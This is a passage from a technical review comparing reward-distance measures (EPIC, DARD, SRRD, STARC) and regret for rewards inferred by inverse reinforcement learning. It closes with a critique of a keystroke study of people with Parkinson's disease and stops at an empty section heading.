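The PointMass rewards were formulas that give a sensible value for any transition, but a reward learned from behaviour may not. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that EPIC draws the start and end of each step independently, so its averages include impossible steps, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A neural network trained on real movements still returns a number for such a step, but its training data did not constrain that number.

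For human demonstrations this affects most of the average. A driver's next state is always close to her present one, and an independent draw almost never is. Two networks that agree on everything she did could therefore disagree on most of the transitions that EPIC uses to remove the shaping. (A weighted sum of a few features is less exposed, because the weights that fit the real steps also fix the values of the impossible ones.)

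Wulfe and colleagues keep the structure of EPIC and change where the states come from. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\bar{R}(s',N') - \bar{R}(s,N) - \gamma\,\bar{R}(N,N').$$

Here $\bar{R}(X,Y)$ is the mean reward for steps from $X$ to $Y$, averaged over actions. $N$ stands for the states that could follow $s$ and $N'$ for those that could follow $s'$, both according to a model of the environment's transitions. For a driver in the left lane at 30 metres per second, the average for leaving that state covers only what could happen in the next moment. The shaping still cancels as before, with separate average potentials for the states after $s$ and the states after $s'$. The term $\bar{R}(N,N')$ remains imperfect because it pairs a possible successor of $s$ with a possible successor of $s'$, and the step between them may not be feasible,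 though the two states are at least near each other.

The DARD experiments used two simulations: Bouncing Balls, in which an agent crosses a scene full of moving balls, and Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target. Each experiment measured the distance from the true reward to several others, then trained a policy on each reward and measured how much true reward that policy collected. The labels for the learned rewards came from the true reward, not from people. One test reward was equivalent to the true one on feasible steps and returned random noise on impossible ones. The distances below use coverage from random actions.

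| Task | Reward | DARD | EPIC | True return of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible steps | 0.000 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from numerical labels | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Same, with impossible steps in training | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible steps | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
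| Reacher | Learned from numerical labels | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Same, with impossible steps in training | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Reacher | Learned from preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.690 for a well-fitted reward, close to the 0.71 for an unrelated one. The distance falls to 0.014 when the training data include impossible steps, so the high distance came from leaving those steps out. For the reward trained without them, the plain Pearson distance, which uses no canonicalisation, is 0.642, so EPIC's correction made the result slightly worse. In Reacher, the reward learned from preferences is closer to the true reward under EPIC than the one learned from numerical labels, although its policy collects less than half as much reward.

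DARD gets that order right, but the distances are 0.064 and 0.050, a very small gap for such a large difference in behaviour. Its values also depend heavily on which transitions the dataset covers. The distance for Reacher's reward learned from numerical labels rises from 0.050 to 0.184 when the transitions come from an expert policy instead of random actions. So DARD values from different datasets aren't comparable.

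Using DARD on human data requires a transition model, which the researcher usually has to learn too. In these experiments, learned models gave nearly the same distances as the true simulators, except in Reacher with expert coverage, where the distances were too small. DARD also assumes that the transitions stay the same, so unlike EPIC, it cannot detect differences that would matter only if the transitions changed. Wulfe and colleagues also warn that when time steps are short and the reward is smooth, as in many recordings of movement, all the steps available from a state have almost the same reward. Because DARD compares a transition with its neighbours, canonicalisation then leaves mostly noise. Driving data sampled ten times a second could easily have this problem.

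### Transitions missing from the data

Sometimes a researcher has reward values only for the transitions in a dataset, and none for the others. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, call this transition sparsity and note how quickly it arises. A 10-by-10 grid has 100 states and at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

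The usual way of computing EPIC from samples adds up the known rewards for leaving a state and divides by the number of transitions there should have been. When many are missing, the average is too close to zero and cancels only part of the shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues measured this effect in an example with eight states. They took a reward of 1 everywhere, added random shaping a thousand times, and canonicalised the same transition each time. The canonicalised reward should never change, but its standard deviation rose from 0 with every transition present to 2.84 with a third missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

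Their own distance, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), builds its averages from states that follow each other in the data. It begins with three averages:

$$\gamma\,\bar{R}(s',S_1) - \bar{R}(s,S_2) - \gamma\,\bar{R}(S_3,S_4).$$

$S_1$ stands for the states seen after $s'$, and $S_2$ for those seen after $s$ (leaving out states where an episode ends). $S_3$ covers all starting states in the sample and $S_4$ all the states that follow them. The first two averages are local, like DARD's, and the last covers the whole sample, like EPIC's. On their own they leave some shaping behind, because the four groups of states have different average potentials. SRRD removes it with four more averages:

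$$\gamma^2\,\bar{R}(S_1,S_5) - \gamma\,\bar{R}(S_2,S_6) + \gamma\,\bar{R}(S_3,S_6) - \gamma^2\,\bar{R}(S_4,S_5),$$

where $S_5$ follows $S_1$ and $S_6$ follows $S_2$. The potentials of $S_1$ to $S_4$ cancel against the leftovers, and those of $S_5$ and $S_6$ each appear twice with opposite signs. Only the last two averages pair states that need not follow each other. Even these contain some real steps, because every state in $S_1$ is also in $S_4$ and every state in $S_2$ is also in $S_3$.

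Nyanhongo and colleagues support this with a theorem that bounds the leftover shaping relative to the size of the reward. The bound for SRRD is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. In the worst case of the proof, however, the leftover shaping itself has the same limit for all three methods. The bounds differ because the proof divides that limit by the number of terms in each formula, and SRRD has the most, so its smaller bound is weaker evidence than it looks. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee this ranking of the methods in practice.

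The experiments are more persuasive. They used 20-by-20 versions of a grid world and Bouncing Balls, with pairs of equivalent rewards whose shaping was one to five times as large as the reward. Transitions were sampled from 1 to 2,000 runs of a random policy, and the distances were averaged over 200 trials. As the sample grew, SRRD approached the correct distance of 0 fastest, generally followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, coverage stayed below 10% regardless of the number of runs. EPIC then did about as badly as a Pearson distance with no canonicalisation, and SRRD did clearly best.

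They also tested whether rewards inferred from the same agent are closer together than rewards from different agents, as a measure of repeatability should show. They inferred many rewards from separate batches of each agent's behaviour and classified each reward by its nearest neighbours. Two of the datasets contain human demonstrations. In one, people grouped as novice, moderate or expert players play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The other, Robomimic, is a collection of robot-manipulation recordings, and the task was to tell apart a single human expert, a mixed group of people and a machine. The table gives the percentage of rewards classified correctly using each distance, for two standard IRL methods.

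| Data and IRL method | No canonicalisation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, maximum entropy | 67.8 | 69.1 | 68.7 | 71.2 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, adversarial | 68.2 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
| Robomimic, maximum entropy | 82.3 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.8 |
| Robomimic, adversarial | 85.9 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 91.8 |

Across all datasets and rewards, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. But on the *Montezuma's Revenge* data, its accuracy was only about four points higher than with no canonicalisation. The inferred rewards may also differ in ways other than potential shaping, and none of these methods removes those differences. The *Montezuma's Revenge* classes are skill levels, so the result doesn't show that the distance could be used to identify an individual player.

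### Reading a distance between two inferred rewards

If Monday's and Thursday's inferred rewards for one driver are 0.6 apart in SRRD distance, on a scale where 0.71 means unrelated, the driver's reward may still not have changed. Nyanhongo and colleagues obtained distances of this size from a single reward. They inferred a reward for a simulated agent on a 15-by-15 grid, drew two samples from it, shaped them, and compared them. The correct distance was 0, but SRRD gave between 0.56 and 0.64, depending on how they chose the transitions, and 0.58 even with every feasible transition included. EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. No demonstrator's noisy choices were involved in the comparison.

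Estimation noise increases distances further. Because a distance can't be negative, errors don't cancel out, and any random difference between two fits lowers their correlation and makes the distance positive. When Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, all the canonicalised distances became about as poor as the plain Pearson distance. An inferred distance therefore needs to be compared with a noise floor, the distance expected between two fits when the demonstrator's reward hasn't changed.

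To estimate the floor for Monday, a researcher can sample Monday's trips at random with replacement, drawing as many trips as the original data contains, and infer a reward from the sample. Two such rewards give one distance, and repeating the process a few hundred times gives a distribution of distances. The researcher should resample whole trips, because successive moments within a trip aren't independent. Each refit should also start from a new random point, so that the floor includes variation between training runs. The coverage distribution, discount factor and canonicalisation method have to match those of the Monday–Thursday comparison. The confidence intervals that Gleave and colleagues report can't replace this floor, because they cover only the error from computing the distance between two fixed rewards on a finite sample of transitions.

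Resampling sets the floor somewhat too low because it counts the noise in Monday's original fit as part of her reward. Suppose noise makes up a fifth of the variance in a canonical reward. Two fits to independent data from the same driver would then correlate at 0.80, a distance of 0.32, but two resampled fits would correlate at about 0.83, a distance of 0.29. Splitting Monday's trips in half and comparing the halves sets the floor too high. Each half has twice the noise variance because it has half the data, so the distance would be about 0.41. The two methods give a range for the floor.

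If the Monday–Thursday distance exceeds, say, 95% of the resampled distances and is clearly above the split-half value, noise in her choices is unlikely to explain it. The same comparison works for two drivers, but each needs a separate noise floor because the reward inferred for a driver with fewer trips is noisier.

The correction for noise has to use correlations, because subtracting the floor from a distance doesn't give the real distance. Suppose two drivers' true canonical rewards correlate at 0.90, which is a distance of 0.22, and noise again makes up a fifth of the variance in each fit. Their inferred rewards then correlate at 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, a distance of 0.37. Subtracting the floor of 0.32 leaves only 0.06 (computed before rounding), which would make the drivers seem almost identical. A distance $D$ corresponds to a correlation of $1 - 2D^2$, and dividing 0.72 by 0.80 recovers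 0.90. This is Spearman's attenuation formula again, applied across transitions instead of across people.

Two rewards may differ even when the distance between them is below the floor. With five trips per driver, the floor may be so high that the distance between a cautious driver's reward and a reckless driver's would fall below it.

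## Comparing rewards by the policies they produce

Suppose an engineer builds a car that drives by the reward inferred from Monday's trips, but its owner's true values are those inferred from Thursday's. To find out how much the owner loses, the engineer can compute the best policy for each reward and score it under the other one. The engineer can't work out that loss from knowing only that the distance between the two rewards is 0.3.

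Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under Monday's reward $R_1$, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be optimal policies for $R_1$ and for Thursday's reward $R_2$. The regret under $R_1$ of following $\pi_2$ is

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2).$$

It is zero if Thursday's policy does as well as possible by Monday's standard, and it can't be negative. The regret in the other direction, $J_2(\pi_2) - J_2(\pi_1)$, can be very different, as a single decision with invented rewards shows:

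| Action | Monday's reward | Thursday's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the lorry | 10 | 0 |
| Change lane | 9 | 10 |
| Drop back | 0 | 8 |

Under Monday's reward the best action is to follow, and under Thursday's it is to change lane. Changing lane is only 1 worse than following under Monday's reward, but following is 10 worse than changing lane under Thursday's. A car built on Thursday's reward would therefore nearly satisfy the Monday driver, while a car built on Monday's would give the Thursday driver the worst option. The Pearson distance between the columns is 0.84 in either order, so it can't show this asymmetry.

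Regret has the units of the reward used to calculate it, and an inferred reward has no fixed units. Dividing regret by the gap between the best and worst possible returns under that reward removes the units, which gives 0.1 and 1 here. If a reward is zero everywhere, the gap is zero and the division is undefined. Every policy is optimal for such a reward, so regret under it is always 0. When a policy optimised for the zero reward is scored under the other reward, its regret depends on which policy the optimiser returns.

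Unlike Cohen's kappa, regret reflects how much each disagreement matters. For one-step decisions, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) expresses regret as an average over situations. A situation contributes zero if both rewards have the same best action, and otherwise contributes the loss from taking the wrong action. The two driver models that disagreed in 16 of 100 situations had a kappa of 0.11. If each disagreement were a near tie that reduced the reward by 0.01, the average regret would be 0.0016.

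### Different rewards, same policy

Researchers have usually evaluated a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, and they point out that it can make a good reward look bad or a bad one look good.

Comparing rewards by the policies they produce gives a false positive when a wrong reward leads to the right behaviour. Suppose a person likes place A best, then B, then C, and the inferred reward has the order A, C, B. A policy trained on either reward goes to A, so each policy has zero regret under the other reward. If the road to A closes, the policy trained on the inferred reward goes to C, the person's least favourite place.

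The two rewards that Gleave and colleagues compared on a grid with a cliff, called Path and Cliff, show the same problem with a change in the transitions instead of a closed road. Their EPIC distance of 0.27 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.85, but without slipping the regret is zero, because both send the agent along the middle of the grid's three rows. When the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff takes the top row, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a fall that costs 4. (Roughly, the detour pays once the chance of falling exceeds one in four.)

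False negatives occur when the optimiser fails to find a good policy for a good reward, because the resulting high regret makes the reward look bad. Training is also slow. In the PointMass task, training one policy took about 16 minutes, and training three for each of five rewards took over four hours, whereas the quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

### EPIC's bound on regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance guarantees low regret, without anyone having to train a policy:

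$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2).$$

Here $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ is the root mean square of the reward, and $K$ limits how far the two optimal policies can depart from the coverage distribution. Neither policy may make any transition, at any time step, more than $K$ times as often as that transition occurs in the coverage distribution. If a policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no $K$ is large enough and the guarantee does not apply. Broad coverage avoids this problem, but putting weight on impossible transitions makes $K$ larger than necessary.

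The factor of 16 comes from three steps in the proof. The EPIC distance $D$ is half the root-mean-square gap between the two canonical rewards after each is scaled to a root mean square of 1, so the average gap is at most $2D$. This gap can change a policy's return by at most $2KD/(1-\gamma)$, and the loss compares two policies, so it is at most twice that. Returning to the original units multiplies the bound by the size of the canonical reward, which is at most $4\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ because canonicalisation adds four terms, none larger than the reward itself.

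The bound holds for any transition probabilities that meet the coverage condition, so it applies to worlds with and without slipping. But it is very loose. Take the driver who is either behind a lorry or on the open road, with a reward of 2 for arriving on the open road, a discount factor of 0.5 and equal coverage of the four transitions. A policy may repeat one transition forever, so $K$ is 4, and $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ is 1.41. The bound is then about $181D$. The most she can possibly lose is 4, so the bound says something only when $D$ is below 0.022, which requires a correlation above 0.999. Two fits to the same person's behaviour will rarely agree that closely. The theorem's practical value is mainly in the limit, since it guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero. (For continuous states the proof also needs rewards that change smoothly, because an optimal policy could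 otherwise follow a route of zero probability on which the reward could be anything.)

A large EPIC distance doesn't imply high regret, and Gleave and colleagues show that no distance between rewards could imply it in every environment. Their counterexample is an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. If rewards don't depend on the action, all policies earn the same there, so regret is zero for every pair of such rewards. A traffic jam is similar, since cautious and reckless drivers both sit still.

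### STARC: a distance for one environment

A lower bound is possible if the distance depends on the environment. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of such distances, called standardised reward comparison (STARC) metrics. Each metric canonicalises and then normalises both rewards, and measures the distance between the results.

A STARC canonicalisation has to remove potential shaping and also differences in how a reward divides its value among the possible next states. If a lane change succeeds half the time, a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure encourages it exactly as much as a reward of 1 for either outcome. EPIC can put a positive distance between two such rewards. One canonicalisation that removes both differences is

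$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right] - V^{\pi}(s),$$

where the average is over the next states that action $a$ can lead to. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as choosing actions at random. The result shows how much better or worse the action is than what the fixed policy would achieve on average from that state.

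For the two-state driver, the reward for arriving on the open road gives the random policy a value of 2 from either state. Moving to the open road from behind the lorry therefore has a canonical value of 2 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 1, and staying behind the lorry has −1. Under the reward for being on the open road, the same steps have canonical values of 0.25 and −0.25. In this small example, the canonical values match EPIC's.

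Normalising divides each canonical reward by its size, for instance the square root of the sum of its squared values. Both rewards are then 0.5 for steps that end on the open road and −0.5 for the rest, so the distance between them is zero. With this choice of size and distance, opposite rewards are 2 apart.

### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues ask two things of a distance $d$. It is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, for any two rewards and any policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with $J_2(\pi') \ge J_2(\pi)$,

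$$J_1(\pi) - J_1(\pi') \le U \cdot \left(\max J_1 - \min J_1\right) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

In words, if someone switches policies because $R_2$ recommends it, their loss in $R_1$ return, as a share of the range of possible $R_1$ returns, is at most a constant times the distance. The distance is complete if there is also a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two rewards, some switch that $R_2$ permits loses at least $L$ times the distance, as a share of the same range. A complete distance must also be zero between two rewards that each give all policies the same return. So under a sound and complete distance, worst-case regret is low if and only if the distance is small.

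These definitions cover all policies, not just optimal ones, so they handle the example of places A, B and C. Optimising either reward leads to A, but switching from B to C raises the inferred reward and leaves the person worse off, so a sound distance between the two rewards can't be zero. Covering all policies also makes the guarantee relevant when the optimiser stops early.

STARC metrics have both properties because of how returns depend on rewards. Each policy has a discounted count of how often it makes each transition. For example, a driver who stays on the open road forever has a count of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 for that transition. Multiplying each count by the transition's reward and adding the results gives the policy's return. A reward therefore acts as a direction in the space of counts, and the policies furthest along it have the highest returns. Shaping and redistribution among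 next states change the reward only in directions that don't affect how policies compare. Canonicalisation removes those directions and normalisation removes differences in length, which leaves the angle between the two rewards in the directions that do matter. When this angle is small, the two rewards rank nearly all policies alike, and choosing by the wrong reward where they disagree loses little return. As the angle grows, there are always some policies that the two rewards rank differently, with a loss of return that grows with the angle.

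This doesn't contradict Gleave and colleagues' counterexample, because they ruled out a lower bound for distances that must work in every environment. In the environment where states change at random, STARC's canonicalisation maps every reward that depends only on states to zero, so the STARC distance is zero too.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other sound and complete distance must agree with theirs up to constant factors. They call this "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the difference between rewards. However, constant factors and estimation error can still make a single distance hard to interpret. In the Reacher simulation, they estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it at 0.90 on the scale that runs to 2, although the correct distance was 0. Their estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The order was right,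 but 0.90 alone would have suggested a substantial disagreement.

### Why EPIC can have a regret bound and still be unsound

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment. They also prove a more general version of Gleave and colleagues' regret bound. The two results are compatible because EPIC's bound is proportional to the size of the reward function, $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$, whereas soundness compares regret with the range of returns that policies can achieve. $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ can be very large even when that range is very small.

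For example, suppose the driver has a third state, a lay-by, which she can reach from the open road but never directly from behind the lorry. Two inferred rewards both give 1,000 for the impossible jump from behind the lorry to the lay-by. Arriving on the open road earns 1 under one reward and −1 under the other, and nothing else earns anything. With equal weight on every pair of start and end states, the EPIC distance is about 0.002, because the shared 1,000 dominates the correlation. Yet the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Following the wrong one loses the driver 2, which is everything she could have gained. That loss is under 1% of $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$, which is about 333, so EPIC's bound is correct. Dropping the impossible jump from the coverage distribution would not help much, since canonicalisation spreads its value to the possible steps.

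Skalse and colleagues argue that the range of returns is the right scale to use because people care how much of the attainable reward they lose. This seems right for a driver on a known road network. But EPIC is meant to apply in environments the researcher hasn't seen. If someone built a slip road from the lorry's lane to the lay-by, the 1,000 would matter more than anything else.

DARD, the dynamics-aware distance, has no proven regret bound. Skalse and colleagues also show that it is not complete. In their example, actions have no effect and two rewards differ only on impossible steps. All policies are equally good under both rewards, but the DARD distance between the rewards is positive.

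They tested how well the distances track regret in 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric described above. Measuring size and distance by absolute instead of squared values raised the STARC figure to 0.873, while a poor choice of these measures reduced EPIC's to 0.052. Even a correlation of 0.856 leaves about a quarter of the variance in regret unexplained. The test measured regret for optimal policies only, whereas the theorems concern worst-case regret. The rewards were also random tables of values, not inferred from anyone's behaviour.

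### The PointMaze experiment

Gleave and colleagues tested learned rewards in their PointMaze task, where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. In a test version, the wall is in a different position, so a policy trained in the first maze runs into it.

They learned four rewards from data generated using the true reward. One was fitted to numerical reward labels and another to preferences between short stretches of behaviour. The other two were learned with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) from 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations; one depends only on the state, and the other also depends on the action. AIRL trains a reward network and a policy network, called the generator, against each other. The reward network learns a reward that is high for the expert's transitions and low for the generator's, while the generator learns to imitate the expert by maximising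 that reward as it changes.

The researchers then discarded the generator and trained policies from scratch on each finished reward, in both mazes. They measured EPIC distances to the true reward using transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two. Mirage, in the last row, is a reward they wrote by hand. Returns are under the true reward, so values closer to zero are better.

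| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Generator's return | New policy, training maze | New policy, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Numerical labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
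| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the learned rewards, distance predicted the outcome well, even in a maze that none of them had been trained on. The table also contains a false negative, which Gleave and colleagues warn about. In the test maze, policies trained on the preference reward scored higher on the true reward than policies trained on the true reward. No policy can score higher on the true reward than one that is optimal for it, so the gap of 1.55 must be training error, and a regret of 1 or 2 in this task means little.

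The AIRL rows matter most for inverse reinforcement learning. Both generators did as well as a policy trained on the true reward, so anyone who checked only whether AIRL reproduced the expert's behaviour would have concluded that it had worked. But new policies trained on the same rewards failed badly, even in the original maze. The researchers had kept the best of five AIRL runs, so an unlucky run doesn't explain the failure. They suggest that the rewards are reasonable for the transitions the generator makes but wrong elsewhere, including for the transitions a new policy makes when it starts training.

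That is plausible, but the distance for the second AIRL reward with expert coverage is 0.930, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.73 with the true reward on the transitions that the AIRL reward should fit best. EPIC's averages may be partly responsible, because they include impossible steps for which AIRL had no training data, but the failure of the new policies doesn't depend on those averages.

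Mirage is more worrying for anyone who relies on distances. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The expert hardly ever goes there, so the EPIC distance with expert coverage is 0.00005. Random actions seldom lead there either, so with random coverage Mirage seems closer to the true reward than the reward learned from numerical labels does. But a policy trained on Mirage did about as badly as the worst AIRL policy. Only the mixture, which gets around the wall and then wanders, reached the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.397.

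### Rewards compared only where demonstrators went

Recordings of people resemble the expert's transitions. A competent driver heads for what she wants and avoids what she dislikes, so her trips contain little evidence about the states she avoids. Suppose the rewards inferred from Monday and Thursday agree at every recorded moment, but Thursday's happens to give a high value to driving on the hard shoulder, where she never went. The distance on her recorded trips is close to zero, and a car optimised for Thursday's reward drives on the hard shoulder. An optimiser looks for high reward wherever it exists, so it is likely to find exactly the errors that the recordings could not correct. (A weighted sum of speed and comfort is safer, because a bonus for the hard shoulder would need a feature of its own.)

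Narrow coverage can also make a good reward appear far from the true one. Gleave and colleagues confined the transitions to a tiny square that excluded the goal. The reward learned from numerical labels was then at a distance of 0.705 from the true reward, about as far as an unrelated reward, even though it had produced near-expert policies. Mirage's distance was still almost exactly zero.

A researcher with a simulator can imitate the mixture by running a model of the driver in it and occasionally switching to random actions. If two rewards are close on the recorded trips but far apart on the mixture, both fit the recorded driving but would lead to different driving elsewhere. Two fits to Monday's trips alone might differ just as much on the hard shoulder, so the noise floor has to be measured on the mixture too before the gap can be taken as evidence that the driver changed. Regret needs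 a noise floor for the same reason. The researcher can get one by refitting Monday's data, training a policy on each fit and scoring the policies under each other's rewards.

More recent evidence from language models also shows that agreement on a fixed dataset can be a poor guide to the policy a reward will produce. Developers train chatbots with reward models, which score the chatbot's answers. They usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks pairs of answers the way the true reward would. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to answers the chatbot currently writes, which may differ a lot from those in a benchmark. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports tests of which accuracy measures predict how much a language model improves. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 predicted improvement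 substantially less well than the alternatives and correlated negatively with it. The "true" reward in these tests was another reward model, not human judgement, so the result concerns how well one model's scores carry over to another's, which is similar to comparing two inferred rewards when neither is known to be right.

### Which comparison answers which question

| Question about two inferred rewards | Comparison |
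|---|---|
| Do they predict the same choices in the recorded situations? | Cohen's kappa between the predicted actions |
| How much would a person with the first reward lose if a machine optimised the second? | Regret under the first reward, in the environment where the machine will operate |
| Do they rank all policies alike in this environment? | A STARC metric |
| Would they still agree if the environment changed? | EPIC with broad coverage, plus regret in several altered environments |

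Low regret on the recorded roads is enough for an engineer whose car will stay on those roads, however different the two rewards look. But a psychologist who wants to conclude that the driver valued the same things on Monday and Thursday needs more evidence, because regret in a traffic jam would be low between almost any two drivers.

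## The same person measured in two sessions

A researcher has to fit a separate reward to each day to find out whether a driver valued the same things on Monday and Thursday. IRL studies rarely seem to do this for more than one person. Kim and colleagues repeated their training runs on a single set of recordings, and Ozkan, Rocque and Ma recorded the same scenarios thirty times but had only one driver. One exception is Bondade's keystroke study, a single-author preprint from June 2026. Psychologists have much more retest evidence on the parameters of learning and decision models, which are related to inferred rewards but aren't full reward functions.

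### Thirty-one people typing twice

The keystroke data come from 85 people, 42 of them with Parkinson's disease, who typed freely for about five minutes. Thirty-one of them typed again weeks to months later. Bondade treats every keystroke as a choice of flight time, the pause between one key and the next. He sorted everyone's flight times into five equally full bins, from fast to slow, and gave each bin $a$ its average flight time $v_a$. The reward for choosing bin $a$ at keystroke $t$ is

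$$R = -w_{\text{speed}}\,v_a - w_{\text{cons}}\,|v_a - c_t| - w_{\text{hand}}\,h_t v_a.$$

The second term rewards a steady rhythm, with $c_t$ halfway between the previous flight time and the average of the last ten. In the third term, $h_t$ is 1 if the next key needs the other hand and 0 otherwise. A softmax rule turns these rewards into choice probabilities. The probabilities don't depend on later keystrokes, so the model is a multinomial logit, as Bondade acknowledges. His results therefore show how well taste weights in one-step choices repeat, but they don't test the stability of rewards that people pursue over a sequence of actions.

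He reports the following for the speed weight:

| | All 31 people | Parkinson's (18) | Controls (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.903 | 0.940 | 0.880 |
| Standard error of measurement | 0.434 | 0.272 | 0.595 |
| Minimal detectable change | 1.204 | 0.754 | 1.65 |

(The last figure for controls follows from their standard error.) The ICC is high within each group as well as overall, though mixing patients with healthy typists could have raised the overall figure.

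The weight ranks people consistently, but it is much less useful for following one patient, which is the use Bondade proposes. Clinicians score motor symptoms on a scale from 0 to 108, and across patients the weight falls by 0.072 per point. A change of 1.204 is therefore equivalent to about 17 points, but the patients' scores ranged only from 7 to 39.5. The threshold for patients alone is equivalent to about 10 points. Both conversions assume that as one patient's disease progresses, the weight falls by the same amount per point as it does across patients, which the study doesn't test.

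Having too few keystrokes doesn't seem to explain most of the change between sessions. Bondade resampled each person's keystrokes and got a median standard error of 0.115. Halving the data would raise this to about 0.16, but the square of that is still only about a seventh of the error variance between sessions. The true share may be larger, because a few people with very noisy weights could raise the between-session variance without affecting the median. The rest of the change could reflect the day, the text people typed or a real change in their condition.

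### Would typing speed repeat as well?

Bondade doesn't report an ICC for average flight time, although one could be calculated from the same recordings. Without it, we can't tell whether fitting a reward made the measurement more repeatable.

The two ICCs should probably be close. If the reward contained only the speed term, the best-fitting weight would make the model's average flight time equal the typist's. A slower average would always give a lower weight, so ranking people by weight would be the same as ranking them by average flight time, calculated from the bin averages. Only the rhythm and hand terms can make the two rankings differ.

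The speed weight and average flight time don't seem to differ much in practice. Their correlations with the severity of motor symptoms are −0.607 and 0.585. Bondade emphasizes that the speed weight correlates more strongly with severity than two more elaborate analyses of typing statistics do (0.362 and 0.410), but average flight time does too.

He also tests whether the weight helps explain severity beyond what typing speed explains. In a linear regression, speed alone explains 19.4% of the variance in severity, and speed and the weight together explain 33.8%. His preferred estimate of the gain is 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 26.3. A straight line fits the relationship between speed and severity poorly, since the 19.4% corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.44, well below the rank correlation of 0.585. A transformed version of typing speed might therefore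 capture some of what the weight adds.

### Collinear features and a reversed sign

Features are collinear when they rise and fall together, so that the data cannot separate their weights. Bondade's first model had four features, including one for staying close to the recent average and another for staying close to the previous flight time. Those two reference values are usually almost equal, and across the five bins in a typical situation the two features had a correlation of 1.000. In such situations the choices determine only the sum of the two weights, so weights of 1 and 3 fit as well as 3 and 1. If the first session gave one pair and the second gave the other, both weights would look unstable even though the two fits predicted identical typing.

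Merging the two features solved that problem, but a milder one remains. When someone's recent rhythm is fast, a slower keystroke is also further from that rhythm, so the speed and rhythm features fall together, with a correlation of 0.946 in typical situations. In an ordinary regression with two predictors, this correlation would multiply the variance of each weight by 1/(1 − 0.946²), or about 9.5, and so roughly triple its standard error. The speed weight repeated well anyway, because its standard deviation across typists is about 1.4, many times the error from resampling keystrokes. Bondade gives no retest figures for the other two weights.

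Bondade presents the merged model as a way to fix weights with the wrong sign, because 17.6% of typists had a positive speed weight in the first model. But 77% have a negative weight in the merged model (73% elsewhere in the paper), so positive weights became more common. He also leaves it unclear which sign is wrong. A negative weight means that slow keystrokes earn more reward, yet he describes it both as a cost on fast movement and as a preference for faster typing.

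A more serious problem is that the weight's correlation with severity changed from −0.607 to +0.414 when Bondade replaced the five bins with flight times sampled at fixed percentiles. With bins, patients with worse symptoms seem to dislike fast typing more than other patients do, and without bins they seem to dislike it less. He attributes the reversal to this kind of IRL being known to be sensitive to how the researcher defines the actions, and he prefers the bins because the result was stable for anything from three to ten of them. But that stability doesn't show that the bins give the right sign, and neither does the ICC, which would be the same if every weight in both sessions were multiplied by −1.

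### A second device and a null result

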